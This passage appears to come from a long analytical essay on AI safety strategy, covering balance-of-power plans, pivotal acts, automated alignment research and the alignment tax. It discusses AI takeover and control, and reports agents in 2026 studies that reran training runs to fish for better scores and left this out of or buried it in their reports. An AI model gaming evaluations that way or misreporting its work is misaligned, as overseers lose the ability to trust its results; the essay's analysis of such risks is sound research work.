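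Some of these defences require no alignment, since an air filter works regardless of an AI's goals. Others could also help attackers, such as a tool for finding software flaws, which is useful to whoever runs it first. In a comment on the Observatory's article, Herd calls Buterin's approach a stopgap that might provide months to years of extra safety, because it could work against early AGI but not against a superintelligence that invents new kinds of attack. Defenders would then need similarly capable AIs that they could trust to invent new defences, so the need for alignment grows as attackers improve.

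Spreading access to powerful AI would address the fear of a single ruler more directly. A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that even if Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, another company could sell one that did what its customers wanted, and customers would choose that one. Competition would then put AI in many people's hands without any treaty. The commenter explicitly sets alignment aside, but the argument depends on it, because customers can benefit only from an AI that obeys them. Having more developers would also leave the leader a shorter lead to exploit, which helps a balance to form, but it would add more owners, any of whom might launch the attack that Herd fears.

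A treaty enforced by an AI is meant to make the balance permanent. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published before *AI 2040*, American and Chinese superintelligences design an AI called Consensus-1. Its first duty is to enforce the treaty between the two countries, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it, so neither government could quietly turn it against the other. In a variant of the scenario, both countries' AIs recommend the idea to their governments, and the world flourishes without coming under American control.

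An AI that enforces the treaty is the most attractive solution to the problem of broken promises, but it also depends the most on alignment. If the designers made a mistake, nobody could correct it, because an AI that let people change its instructions would also let them abandon the treaty. Both countries would need to understand the new AI well enough to know that it had no hidden loyalty, and they would rely on their own AIs to tell them. If those AIs were misaligned, they could design an enforcer that served their own goals. An enforcer strong enough to overrule two superpowers would also have a decisive strategic advantage, which is what supporters of a balance want to prevent.

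### What people could bargain with

A supporter could still hope that AIs would treat people well without caring about them, because each side would gain from cooperating. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) tests this with a model in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks broke down. If AI could take people's land and energy, their guaranteed share might be much less than they had before AI existed. People could accept a deal that was better than fighting and still be worse off than they are today.

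In the model, people can protect themselves from an AI that doesn't care about them by supplying something it needs or by threatening to damage it. Suppose they need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that this is also enough to maintain the human work and infrastructure that AI relies on. The AI then gains by giving them that share only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output without their help. Once it can manage without them, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce. A more capable AI would probably depend on people less, and they could probably destroy a smaller share of its output, though Mohseni assumes both trends and does not derive them. If AI kept creating new tasks that only humans could do, people would keep their leverage.

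*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result from a different starting point. In the paper, a strong government can force a selfish superintelligence to trade honestly. If no government is strong enough, people's remaining protection is their ability to flee. The superintelligence then never trades with them, and at best it takes little enough that they don't leave.

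For most of his results, Mohseni treats all AIs as one bargaining party, so he doesn't settle what would happen if they competed for human support. Competition might help people for a while, as it helps small countries that two great powers are courting, but those countries have ports, votes or soldiers to offer. If people had nothing that any of the AIs needed, a selfish AI would gain nothing by competing for their support. People would then need at least some powerful systems to care what happened to them. In Mohseni's model, if there is no limit to the resources AI wants, the amount of care people need rises towards complete alignment as AI grows more capable.

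A balance can still be valuable because alignment may not last by itself. Mohseni also considers a population of AIs in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. The aligned ones survive only if something reliably punishes the others, such as monitors that catch them, developers that retire them or customers who leave. Aligned systems could do much of this monitoring, and if they held most of the resources, they could contain a few failures that would be fatal in a world with only one superintelligence. A balance could therefore make imperfect alignment survivable, but only if people have aligned most of the powerful systems before it begins and attackers cannot win with the few unaligned ones.

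## Could a limited AI do enough? How pivotal-act proposals are judged

A pivotal act is meant to need much less alignment than a lasting balance, because one limited AI would do one bounded task. This saves much work only if some task is small enough to be safe and still large enough to protect the world.

### Too weak to help, or too strong to trust

Yudkowsky thinks no such task exists. "There are no pivotal weak acts," he writes in *AGI Ruin*. A weak pivotal act would have to meet three conditions at once:

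- The AI is so weak that it would be harmless even with the wrong goals.
- What it does stops every other project from destroying the world a year later.
- People cannot already do the same thing without AI, since otherwise they could do it today.

He thinks these conditions conflict. The other projects do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the group trying to stop them. Stopping them therefore takes abilities that no human group has, and an AI with those abilities is not harmless.

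A stronger AI could carry out a pivotal act but would need careful alignment. Yudkowsky would accept a substantial risk of mass death, but he doesn't think this makes the work much easier. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting from certain extinction to a fair chance of survival, and that a group that managed this could probably reduce the risk to under 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. If he is right, a limited AI strong enough for a pivotal act needs most of the alignment that the plan was supposed to postpone.

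Training is also a problem. Developers usually let an AI fail at a task many times while it learns, but they couldn't do this with a task like disabling the world's chips, because people would notice the failed attempts. The AI would have to learn on cheap, safe tasks and then behave well on a dangerous one it had never tried.

The best reply comes from Paul Christiano, who agrees with much of Yudkowsky's account of the danger. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided because "no particular act needs to be pivotal". Aligned AIs could speed up alignment research and give convincing demonstrations of the risk. They could also take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Together, these contributions could greatly reduce the risk even if none was decisive.

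Christiano expects AI to become very useful for this work before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. In response to the training problem, he says early AIs will probably carry out big technical projects by combining skills they learned on small tasks with quick feedback, in collaborations that at first include many people. Nobody would have to rehearse a whole project from beginning to end.

This reply exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's third condition. Even if a weak AI can do only what a skilled person can, there may not be enough skilled people. A government that could never hire 100,000 engineers to repair insecure software might be able to run 100,000 copies of an AI no better than an ordinary engineer.

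Yudkowsky can still answer that repaired software does not stop a careless project from finishing its AI. Christiano's route requires other developers to adopt the safety methods, or governments to act on the demonstrations. He admits that stopping people from building powerful AI looks like a hard policy problem, but he thinks the chance of success is much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of the chance of survival. Yudkowsky may be right that no weak act is pivotal, but weak AI might still help people survive.

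### Five tests

The arguments about particular proposals mostly come down to five questions:

- Does it change the situation, or only add to a large pool of good inputs?
- How much alignment does the AI need?
- How much time does it buy?
- What must people do afterwards to keep the result?
- Who would accept it?

How much extra time helps depends on how much work remains. Two extra years are useless if researchers need twenty and can't get any more. The table applies the questions to four proposals. In the last, an AI shows its power, warns people and switches itself off.

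| | Theorem oracle | Fifty fast researchers | Destroying AI chips | Demonstration and shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Change** | None that anyone knows of | Large, if they solve alignment | Large, until people rebuild | Depends on the political response |
| **Alignment needed** | Almost none | A great deal | A great deal | A great deal |
| **Time** | None | Centuries of thought in weeks, but no delay to rivals | Until new chips arrive | None by itself |
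| **Upkeep** | None | Protect the researchers and keep them trustworthy | Prevent chip-making indefinitely | Pass and enforce regulation |
| **Acceptance** | Easy | Doubtful | Very unlikely | Plausible |

### A machine that only proves theorems

In one dialogue, two people keep adding restrictions to an AI they don't trust until it becomes the theorem oracle, which tells its owners only that a theorem they chose has a proof. The restrictions leave an AI with bad goals almost no way to influence anyone, so the oracle needs hardly any alignment.

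It fails on the question of change, though Arbital's entry allows that somebody might think of a brilliant use for it tomorrow.

Events in 2026 came close to testing this. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mathematicians got far more from this than they would from the oracle, because they could read the proofs. Yet the release on 6 October did not change the dangers of AI development. Companies kept training stronger models, and in November Amodei was still asking for ways to slow frontier development.

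Better mathematics could matter more if somebody found a theorem that implied an AI was safe. But nobody knows how to state "this system will not deceive its users" in a form that a proof checker could use, and an oracle that only answers the questions people give it can't formulate that statement for them.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Uploading fifty researchers and running them 10,000 times faster would produce 500,000 researcher-years of thought each calendar year. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff. The fifty uploads would do about a hundred times as much thinking as those staff combined.

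How useful this is depends on how much of alignment research is thinking. A training run that takes a month would feel like about 800 years to the uploaded researchers. Suppose alignment would take thirty years at normal speed, and a tenth of that time is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. The researchers would finish the other 27 years' work in about a day, but the experiments would still take three years. That is longer than the three months to two years that Yudkowsky gave the leading actors in his best case.

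The fifty researchers might also come to share a mistake over what would be centuries for them but a weekend for everyone else. Newcomers and outside critics often correct scientific mistakes by testing accepted ideas, and a small group that had spent so long together might have neither.

Building the machine requires an AI that is already dangerous. *AGI Ruin* gives an AI that is able and authorised to build molecular machines as an example of a system that must work the first time. In Arbital's version, the AI can design and use such machines, but its makers have restricted it from modelling human minds in detail. This precaution is sensible but makes the task harder, because the AI has to copy minds accurately without simulating whole brains to test its design. A slightly faulty copy might seem normal while reasoning worse than the original or caring about different things.

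Even perfect copies would create a political problem, because fifty people who could do 27 years of thinking in a day might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other governments would have to trust them not to use it or try to switch them off.

### Time pressure inside the group

In *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, Thomas Cederborg, who works on how to choose goals for a superintelligent AI, disputes the usual assumption that a group with no rivals left can take as long as it likes. He makes very generous assumptions. In his scenario, a limited AI uploads a team of people with enhanced minds, gives them unlimited time, permanently removes the threat from other projects, and keeps everybody calm and sane. It also ensures that any AI they launch later will have exactly the goals they specify.

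The team keeps improving its enhancement method, and tries each new version on only a quarter of its members in case of side effects. A majority can vote to launch a Sovereign, an AI that would run the future, and can also take away members' votes. Then the most recently enhanced quarter, who are now the most capable, realise that the latest enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, these members may lose all influence over the future. They therefore have a reason to argue for launching quickly, before anyone has examined the plan properly, and they may be very persuasive.

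The danger is that the plan has a flaw nobody has found. Cederborg's example is a version of Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want after reflection. In this version, an imaginary parliament represents everyone's wishes. For years people overlooked that its rules gave extra influence to anyone who valued hurting others for its own sake. He also points out that being good at building an AI with a chosen goal doesn't necessarily make someone good at noticing that the goal is bad.

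Ordinary politics could create the same pressure. Suppose that launching a Sovereign requires a two-thirds vote in a referendum, and that a group with enough votes to win is shrinking every year. Its members might launch their preferred AI while they still can.

One commenter objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal by definition, but Cederborg's argument doesn't depend on whether the act is called pivotal. He grants that each detail makes his scenario less likely, but he needs only one plausible case to refute the claim that removing rivals guarantees enough time.

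A group could reduce the problem by having the limited AI refuse any launch for, say, a hundred years. A faction would then gain nothing by hurrying. But the members would have to adopt the rule before any of them had a reason to oppose it, and choose the waiting period before they knew how long the work would take.

### Destroying the chips

Destroying every AI chip would change the situation, at least until factories replaced them. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory argues that discussions of this act focus too much on hardware and not enough on people. If an AI destroyed the chips, or secretly altered them so that nobody could train AI on them, people would want to make new ones, and they would resist if nobody explained why they couldn't. The AI would then have to suppress humanity for as long as the danger lasted, perhaps forever.

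Barten concludes that suppression is the main part of the plan. An AI able to control everyone permanently could prevent rival projects in countless ways, and destroying chips is only one of them.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano notes that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would be right to see the laboratory as a threat to their survival. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a company to take over in secret.

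Barten's argument is strongest against a secret act with no planned end. A group that needed only five years to finish its research would not have to suppress anybody forever, and people who understood the danger might accept losing their chips for that long. MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict chips indefinitely, but governments would agree to it and could leave. That difference supports Barten's view, because it suggests that making such a restriction last depends mainly on explaining it and getting consent.

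The act does badly on alignment, since even Yudkowsky rejects it because an AI able to carry it out would be needlessly hard to align. It also does badly on upkeep and acceptance, and its one great strength lasts only while somebody enforces it.

### "Gentle foom"

Barten proposes a voluntary alternative called a "gentle foom". "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it soon overtakes everyone. An aligned AI that was about to do this would demonstrate its abilities without hurting anybody, warn people that the next such AI might kill or enslave them, explain that regulation could prevent this, and switch itself off. Humanity would then decide what to do.

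This is by far the easiest of the three powerful acts to defend in public. The AI would try hard not to break laws or damage property, and no small group would end up ruling everyone else. The act might also persuade people who had dismissed human warnings, because they would have seen the danger for themselves.

But such a demonstration needs at least as much alignment as destroying chips would. The AI has to be capable of taking over, choose not to, tell the truth and then give up its power. If it were misaligned, people might discover this only when it failed to switch itself off. A harmless demonstration could also mislead people, because some might conclude from one superintelligence behaving well that the next one would too.

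The act gains no time unless governments respond, and it could speed up the race. A rival that had doubted whether superintelligence was possible would now know that it was, and might guess how much power it offered. The outcome then depends on the regulation that supporters of a halt already want, so gentle foom is best understood as a way to win the political argument for it. If a more modest demonstration by a weaker AI could win that argument, nobody should build a superintelligence to do so.

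### AI that does alignment research

People now mostly discuss a limited AI that would do alignment research. Yudkowsky rejected this idea in 2021 because he thought the work required thinking about both AI design and human psychology. Since then, AI systems have become good enough for researchers to test parts of the idea directly.

AI agents do best when a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved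 the model's score on a separate test the agents had never seen.

The study also collected ideas from 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had up to eight hours each. On all seven faults that the people addressed, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from roughly 150 attempts while the people could not revise their ideas. But being able to learn from so many attempts is also a reason to use agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people earned $150.

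Another experiment used one AI to align a stronger successor, which is closer to what a plan for superintelligence would require. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the Opus model's score on a safety audit to 65 per cent. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent. The audit measured only the same ten faults, so it can't show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

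Agents have done much worse at open-ended research, where they must decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect data unlike a model's training data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for its own running costs, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

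The agents did all the engineering without help, which most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had sensible first ideas, but tested them on data that was too limited and gave up on them too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Both finished with more than half their budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

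Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them, but a different test in October pointed to the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that neither had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment because its method slowed training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that apparently remembered the human paper still did not fully match its method.

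| Test | Who or what judged the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Automatic safety tests | Agents beat the best human ideas on seven faults out of seven |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | Clear rejection of both papers |
| Owen and Bye | Comparison with a human invention | At most 15 per cent of the human gain |

More recent evidence is mixed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models scored 65 per cent on a set of Epoch AI's ordinary tasks, such as planning research projects. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on a November benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges, with 12 hours for each. But METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities useful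 for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Companies have since replaced the models used in the July and October tests, so those failures are poor evidence of what AI will be unable to do in a year or two.

### Whether people could check the work

Christiano's hopes depend partly on checking being much easier than inventing, as he says it is in almost every field of research. The 2026 tests give this some support. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

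Some agents also made checking harder. Both models in Epoch AI's test repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, and most of it was this same trick. These cases were easy to check because the researchers knew what a real improvement would look like.

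*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on superintelligence would lack this advantage, because nobody can safely put a superintelligence in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it shows. An AI that learned from human approval would tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss, even if it was not trying to deceive anyone.

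Combining evidence can also mislead people when every piece is correct. Suppose that five tests would each miss a dangerous AI 20 per cent of the time. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 per cent if the tests fail independently, but could be as high as 20 per cent if they share a blind spot. AI researchers with the same training would be especially likely to share blind spots, and people might then approve a dangerous system with great confidence. Soares has a similar fear that people and AIs would agree on wrong answers.

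This is a serious objection to letting AIs decide when a superintelligence is safe. It is much weaker against using them to write code, search for known faults or prove theorems, because people can reliably check the results. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get reliable work on harder tasks. Researchers could train AIs on tasks that people can judge and hope that good work carries over to the harder ones, or break the harder tasks into parts small enough to judge. Neither is an established solution yet.

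### How much time automated research would save

By Arbital's standard, one more AI tool for alignment researchers would not be pivotal, because it would only add another helpful input. A million AI researchers as good as the best humans would change at least as much as the fifty uploaded researchers would. But only one group would have the uploaded researchers, whereas rival companies have similar AIs and use them to make AI more powerful.

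The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's researchers already use Sol throughout the development of new models. Automated alignment research therefore doesn't delay superintelligence the way destroying chips would. It helps only if it speeds up safety work enough to make up for superintelligence arriving sooner.

Suppose, with invented figures, that human researchers would take three years to build superintelligence and four to work out how to align it. Without AI's help, developers would have to pause for a year to let alignment catch up. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, they need to pause for only about five weeks. But if it makes alignment research only three times faster, superintelligence is ready in less than four months and alignment in sixteen. Developers then have to pause for slightly more than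 a year, which is no shorter than without AI's help. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect AI to speed up alignment research less, which is that developers can measure how capable a model is much more easily than how safe it is.

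## How the alignment tax decides which outcomes are reachable

That pause is one form of the alignment tax, which is the extra time, money, computing power or lost performance involved in building an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one. Every route to safety needs somebody to accept this tax, or to stop the people who won't, so a route that works when the tax is small may be hopeless when it is large.

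### Where the idea comes from

In a talk in San Francisco in August 2019, Paul Christiano described the alignment tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", as quoted in Wiktionary's entry for the term. He had in mind someone who wants an AI that robustly tries to do what she wants and is as capable as possible, but who has to give up some of one to get the other.

Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky, whose Arbital page *Aligning adds time* (2017) compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25 per cent chance of success. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project will normally take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less, so if the careless project needs a year, the careful one would normally need at least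 18 months.

He argues mostly by analogy with other kinds of engineering. Rockets would be far cheaper to design if explosions were acceptable, and NASA has written almost bug-free software at 100 times the usual cost per line. A careful AI project would also have to strengthen every part of its system, because it couldn't know in advance which would fail. It might need people to approve every major action, components simple enough to inspect, and a second AI to check the first.

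These comparisons strongly suggest that alignment takes extra resources, but they don't show whether the increase is 50 per cent or 500 per cent. They may also overstate the difference between the two projects, since even a careless company would do some of this work to sell an AI that does what customers ask.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is at its maximum, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so alignment is impossible in practice and people have to choose between an unaligned AI and no AI. The actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

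### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano distinguishes between accepting the alignment tax and reducing it. People could persuade companies and governments to accept it, or negotiate agreements so that nobody falls behind by doing so. Researchers could reduce it by improving a kind of AI that is easy to align until it can compete, or by finding less burdensome ways to align the kinds that companies already build.

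The alignment tax covers the work of getting an AI to try to do the right thing. Christiano does not apply it to making the AI competent, as a commenter on his post *AI alignment landscape* points out. This makes sense, because a careless developer also has to make its AI competent.

A single figure for the tax can be misleading, because competitors can win in different ways. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates them:

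- A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals.
- It is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run.
- It is date-competitive if its makers can finish it about as soon.

Suppose one project's AI will be twice as capable as its rival's and half the price, but will take 100 days longer to build. It is competitive on performance and cost, but not on date. The better system loses if the first system to reach a certain level can improve itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive strategic advantage. But if billions of AIs gradually take over the world economy over several decades, 100 days hardly matters, and the better system should win.

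Kokotajlo thinks an AI trained to avoid having any large effect on the world could be cheap to build, nearly on time, and good enough for many ordinary jobs. But it would make a poor adviser to a government in a long struggle for power, because it would avoid giving advice that could greatly affect the outcome.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, makes a similar division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He thinks even a 10 per cent loss of performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, and fewer people adopted it, although Leike notes that the products differed in other ways.

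AIs that do alignment research are under less of this pressure, because they don't have to win customers. In Leike's example, the research needed for each new model would cost 1 per cent of the model's development budget if the researchers could use unaligned AIs. If aligned AIs carried a tax of 1,000 per cent, the research would cost only 11 per cent of that budget. But a delay would matter just as much, because the research has to keep up with AI's growing abilities.

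### How competitive is competitive enough

Carlsmith calls the most demanding standard "fully competitive safety". Meeting it would let people safely build ever more powerful AI, up to the most powerful possible, while keeping up with even extremely incautious rivals. This would require an alignment tax close to zero.

He thinks "adequately competitive safety" is enough, which means a tax low enough, given the actual competitors, to avoid a loss of control. A method that doubles development time might be adequate if the nearest rival is three years behind, but it would be useless if ten careless companies were a few weeks behind.

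Any plan that avoids loss of control meets this standard by definition, so the standard can't be used to predict which plans will work. But it does show two ways to make a safety method adequate. Researchers can lower the method's alignment tax, or governments can change the competition so that a project can accept the tax.

### A tax that developers pay once

A simple model shows how much the competition would have to change. Suppose that a careless rival needs *m* months for a stage of development, such as getting from AI that automates programming to superintelligence. A careful project needs (1 + *t*)*m* months, where *t* is the tax. The careful project has a lead of *L* months, and an agreement or a threat delays the rival by another *D* months. The careful project finishes no later than its rival if

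*tm* ≤ *L* + *D*.

The table is an illustration with invented figures. The rival needs 12 months and the careful project has a four-month lead.

| Tax (*t*) | Extra time the careful project needs | Delay needed on top of its lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 months | None |
| 0.5, Yudkowsky's minimum | 6 months | 2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 36 months | 32 months |

With an alignment tax of 0.25, the project can use its lead to absorb the delay. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead". A cautious company can do this alone, but only for as long as its lead lasts.

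Nate Soares and Yudkowsky think a careful project would need a lead of more than a year and security good enough to keep it, as they explain in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn*, a list Soares wrote in 2017. The imaginary company in the list could have an AI improving itself within a year if it were reckless, so a one-year lead would let it take on a tax of up to about 1. Few projects are likely to have such a lead, so a project facing a tax of that size would have to get most of the extra time it needs by delaying its rival.

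A delay helps only if the careful project can use the time. If two countries sabotage each other's data centres and both lose eight months, neither gains on the other, so the delay is useful only if alignment research continues while the chips are idle.

Finishing first may also not be enough, because the careful project still needs time to protect the world from the rival's system. If that takes two months, even the project with a tax of 0.25 needs five months in total but has a lead of only four.

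Spending more on safety research might not make up for a lack of time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main example, they take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5 per cent, the chance would fall to about 54 per cent. If a common rule limited their research on capabilities so that the same progress took 69 months, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent.

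This contrast depends partly on Gan's assumptions that half of the usual progress in safety comes from the passage of time and that each extra unit of computing power adds less than the one before. If AI researchers could turn computing power into safety more efficiently, companies could buy more of the safety they need and wait less.

### A tax that never ends

Some safety problems have solutions that people can reuse with little extra effort. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) gives the example of fire-resistant building materials, which also work for much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. In computer security, however, each advance in computing gives attackers new opportunities, so defenders never finish. Many problems combine the two, requiring a large effort at first and a smaller one forever after.

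A continuing cost can be dangerous even to a side that starts far ahead. In another illustration with invented figures, aligned systems start with 90 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned ones with 10 per cent. Both reinvest what they earn. The unaligned systems grow at a continuous rate of 1.0 a year, which multiplies their resources by about 2.7 every year. The aligned ones grow at 0.9, because they spend part of their income on staying safe. The two groups are equal after

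ln 9 / (1.0 − 0.9) ≈ 22 years.

If the aligned systems grow at only 0.5 a year, the unaligned ones catch up after about 4.4 years.

A ten-year freeze on both groups would only postpone equality from year 22 to year 32, because the unaligned systems would start catching up again as soon as it ended. A larger initial majority wouldn't help much either. If the aligned systems started with 99 per cent, as in Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, they would stay ahead for about 46 years instead of 22.

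People would have to reduce the alignment tax or offset the advantage it gives unaligned systems. A freeze could help reduce the tax if researchers used the time well. Inspectors could offset the advantage by finding and shutting down unaligned systems. They would have to remove just under 10 per cent of those systems' resources every year, indefinitely, to cancel the smaller difference in growth, and about 39 per cent to cancel the larger one.

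The model probably exaggerates the danger of a small tax. At these rates, the unaligned systems would grow about 3.5 billion times larger in 22 years, and they would surely run short of energy or materials long before that. If all growth stopped once the unaligned systems were a thousand times larger, the aligned systems would still have 82 per cent of resources in the slower case, but only 22 per cent in the faster one. A small recurring tax might therefore never matter, while a large one could decide the outcome within a few years.

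Equal capability is also an arbitrary threshold. If attack is easier than defence, the unaligned systems might win well before they catch up.

Kokotajlo points out a conflict between the two kinds of tax. If being early decides everything, nobody has time to align anything. But if it doesn't matter at all, many designs have time to compete, and small differences in cost and performance decide which ones spread. He suggests hoping that being early matters moderately.

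### Which routes suit which tax

The alignment tax is low if a careful project can do the extra alignment work in the time its lead allows, and any lasting disadvantage of the aligned system is too small to matter. It is moderate if alignment requires a delay or a level of enforcement that governments could plausibly provide. It is prohibitive if no realistic delay or enforcement would be enough.

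| Size of the tax | If developers pay it once | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Lasting balance, or a pivotal process that spreads safe methods | Lasting balance |
| Moderate | Verified slowdown, with deterrence as a weaker substitute | Pivotal process or treaty with permanent enforcement |
| Prohibitive | Halt, or a pivotal act if a limited AI is much cheaper to align | Halt, until somebody finds a cheaper method |

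A lasting balance needs the lowest alignment tax of the six outcomes, because nothing in it slows down a system that gains by being unsafe. If the tax is low enough, most developers will adopt safe methods once they hear about them, and the aligned majority can then deal with the few that don't.

A verified slowdown is best suited to a moderate, one-off tax. In the one-off model, the decade that the plan in *AI 2040* is meant to gain would cover a tax of about 10. But if aligned systems remained more expensive after the slowdown ended, the inspections would have to continue, and companies would have a permanent reason to evade them. Critch's AI immune system would suit a continuing tax better because it would keep looking for dangerous systems indefinitely.

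Deterrence is a weaker substitute, because the delay it provides gives nobody much reason to work on alignment.

A pivotal act depends on a separate tax, the one for aligning a limited AI. Suppose that fully aligning a superintelligence carries a tax of 3, but aligning a limited AI for one task carries a tax of only 0.25. With the figures in the first table, the group would finish the limited AI after 15 months, one month before its rival. It could then use that AI to create the years of delay that full alignment needs. This is the strongest argument for a pivotal act in this model. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI strong enough for the task needs nearly as much alignment work as a much safer one, the two taxes are almost the same and the advantage disappears.

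A halt would avoid loss of control at any level of tax, as long as it held. But if the tax is low, a halt would delay the benefits of superintelligence longer than necessary. The case for a halt therefore gets stronger as the estimated tax rises, and it is strongest if nobody knows of an alignment method that would work, however high the tax.

### When the tax is unknown

Developers need some idea of the tax to choose a route this way, and they may not get one until very late. In the first illustration, suppose the careful project expects a tax of 0.25 and plans to finish in month 15, one month before its rival. In month 14 it finds a flaw that will take another ten months to fix, so the tax is actually 1. It now needs its rival to be delayed by eight months, and has two months to persuade governments to arrange this.

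Soares's list describes many ways this could happen. Engineers might want an alarm that goes off when the AI thinks about a forbidden subject, but find that they can't read its thoughts. They might forbid it to think about deceiving people, and discover that it can no longer ask its programmers useful questions. Fixing problems like these could mean redesigning and retraining large parts of the system, taking many months each time.

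The engineers would also be tempted to take a shortcut and keep fixing whatever set off the alarms without finding the cause. Eventually the alarms would stop, but the AI might be no safer. A project that did this would have done less work than the alignment tax required, without realising it.

Soares later warned readers not to take the list as a forecast, since it was a narrow set of examples that came to mind one day. He thinks the real difficulty would come earlier and be more embarrassing, because the developers might see that the AI wanted to kill everyone and have no idea how to change it. In the model, not knowing how to change the AI would be a prohibitive alignment tax.

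*Safety tax functions* points out that the tax also depends on how much risk people will accept. Spending more on safety usually reduces the risk without eliminating it. If people understand a danger well, a little more spending may make them much safer. If they have little idea how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI, the tax for a 50 per cent chance of success could be very different from the tax for a 99 per cent chance. Yudkowsky's minimum of 50 per cent more time was for a project with little better than a one in four chance, so near certainty would presumably take longer.

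Cotton-Barratt expects the alignment tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and lower afterwards. If so, developers can't tell from today's tax how large it will get. A slowdown that held AI at the level of human experts, as in *AI 2040*, would give researchers time to prepare for the period when the tax is highest, but they would have to do so by studying weaker systems.

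This uncertainty is a reason to arrange a delay before anybody knows whether it is necessary. The agreement could end early if it turned out to be unnecessary, but developers who discovered the true alignment tax in month 14 would probably be too late to start negotiating one.

### Why a careless rival might pay

The model also assumes that the rival comes to no harm, although it could lose control of its own AI. In an example by Carlsmith, a country that rushes to build superintelligence first has a 50 per cent chance of causing human extinction. The chance is 60 per cent if its rival rushes and builds it first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

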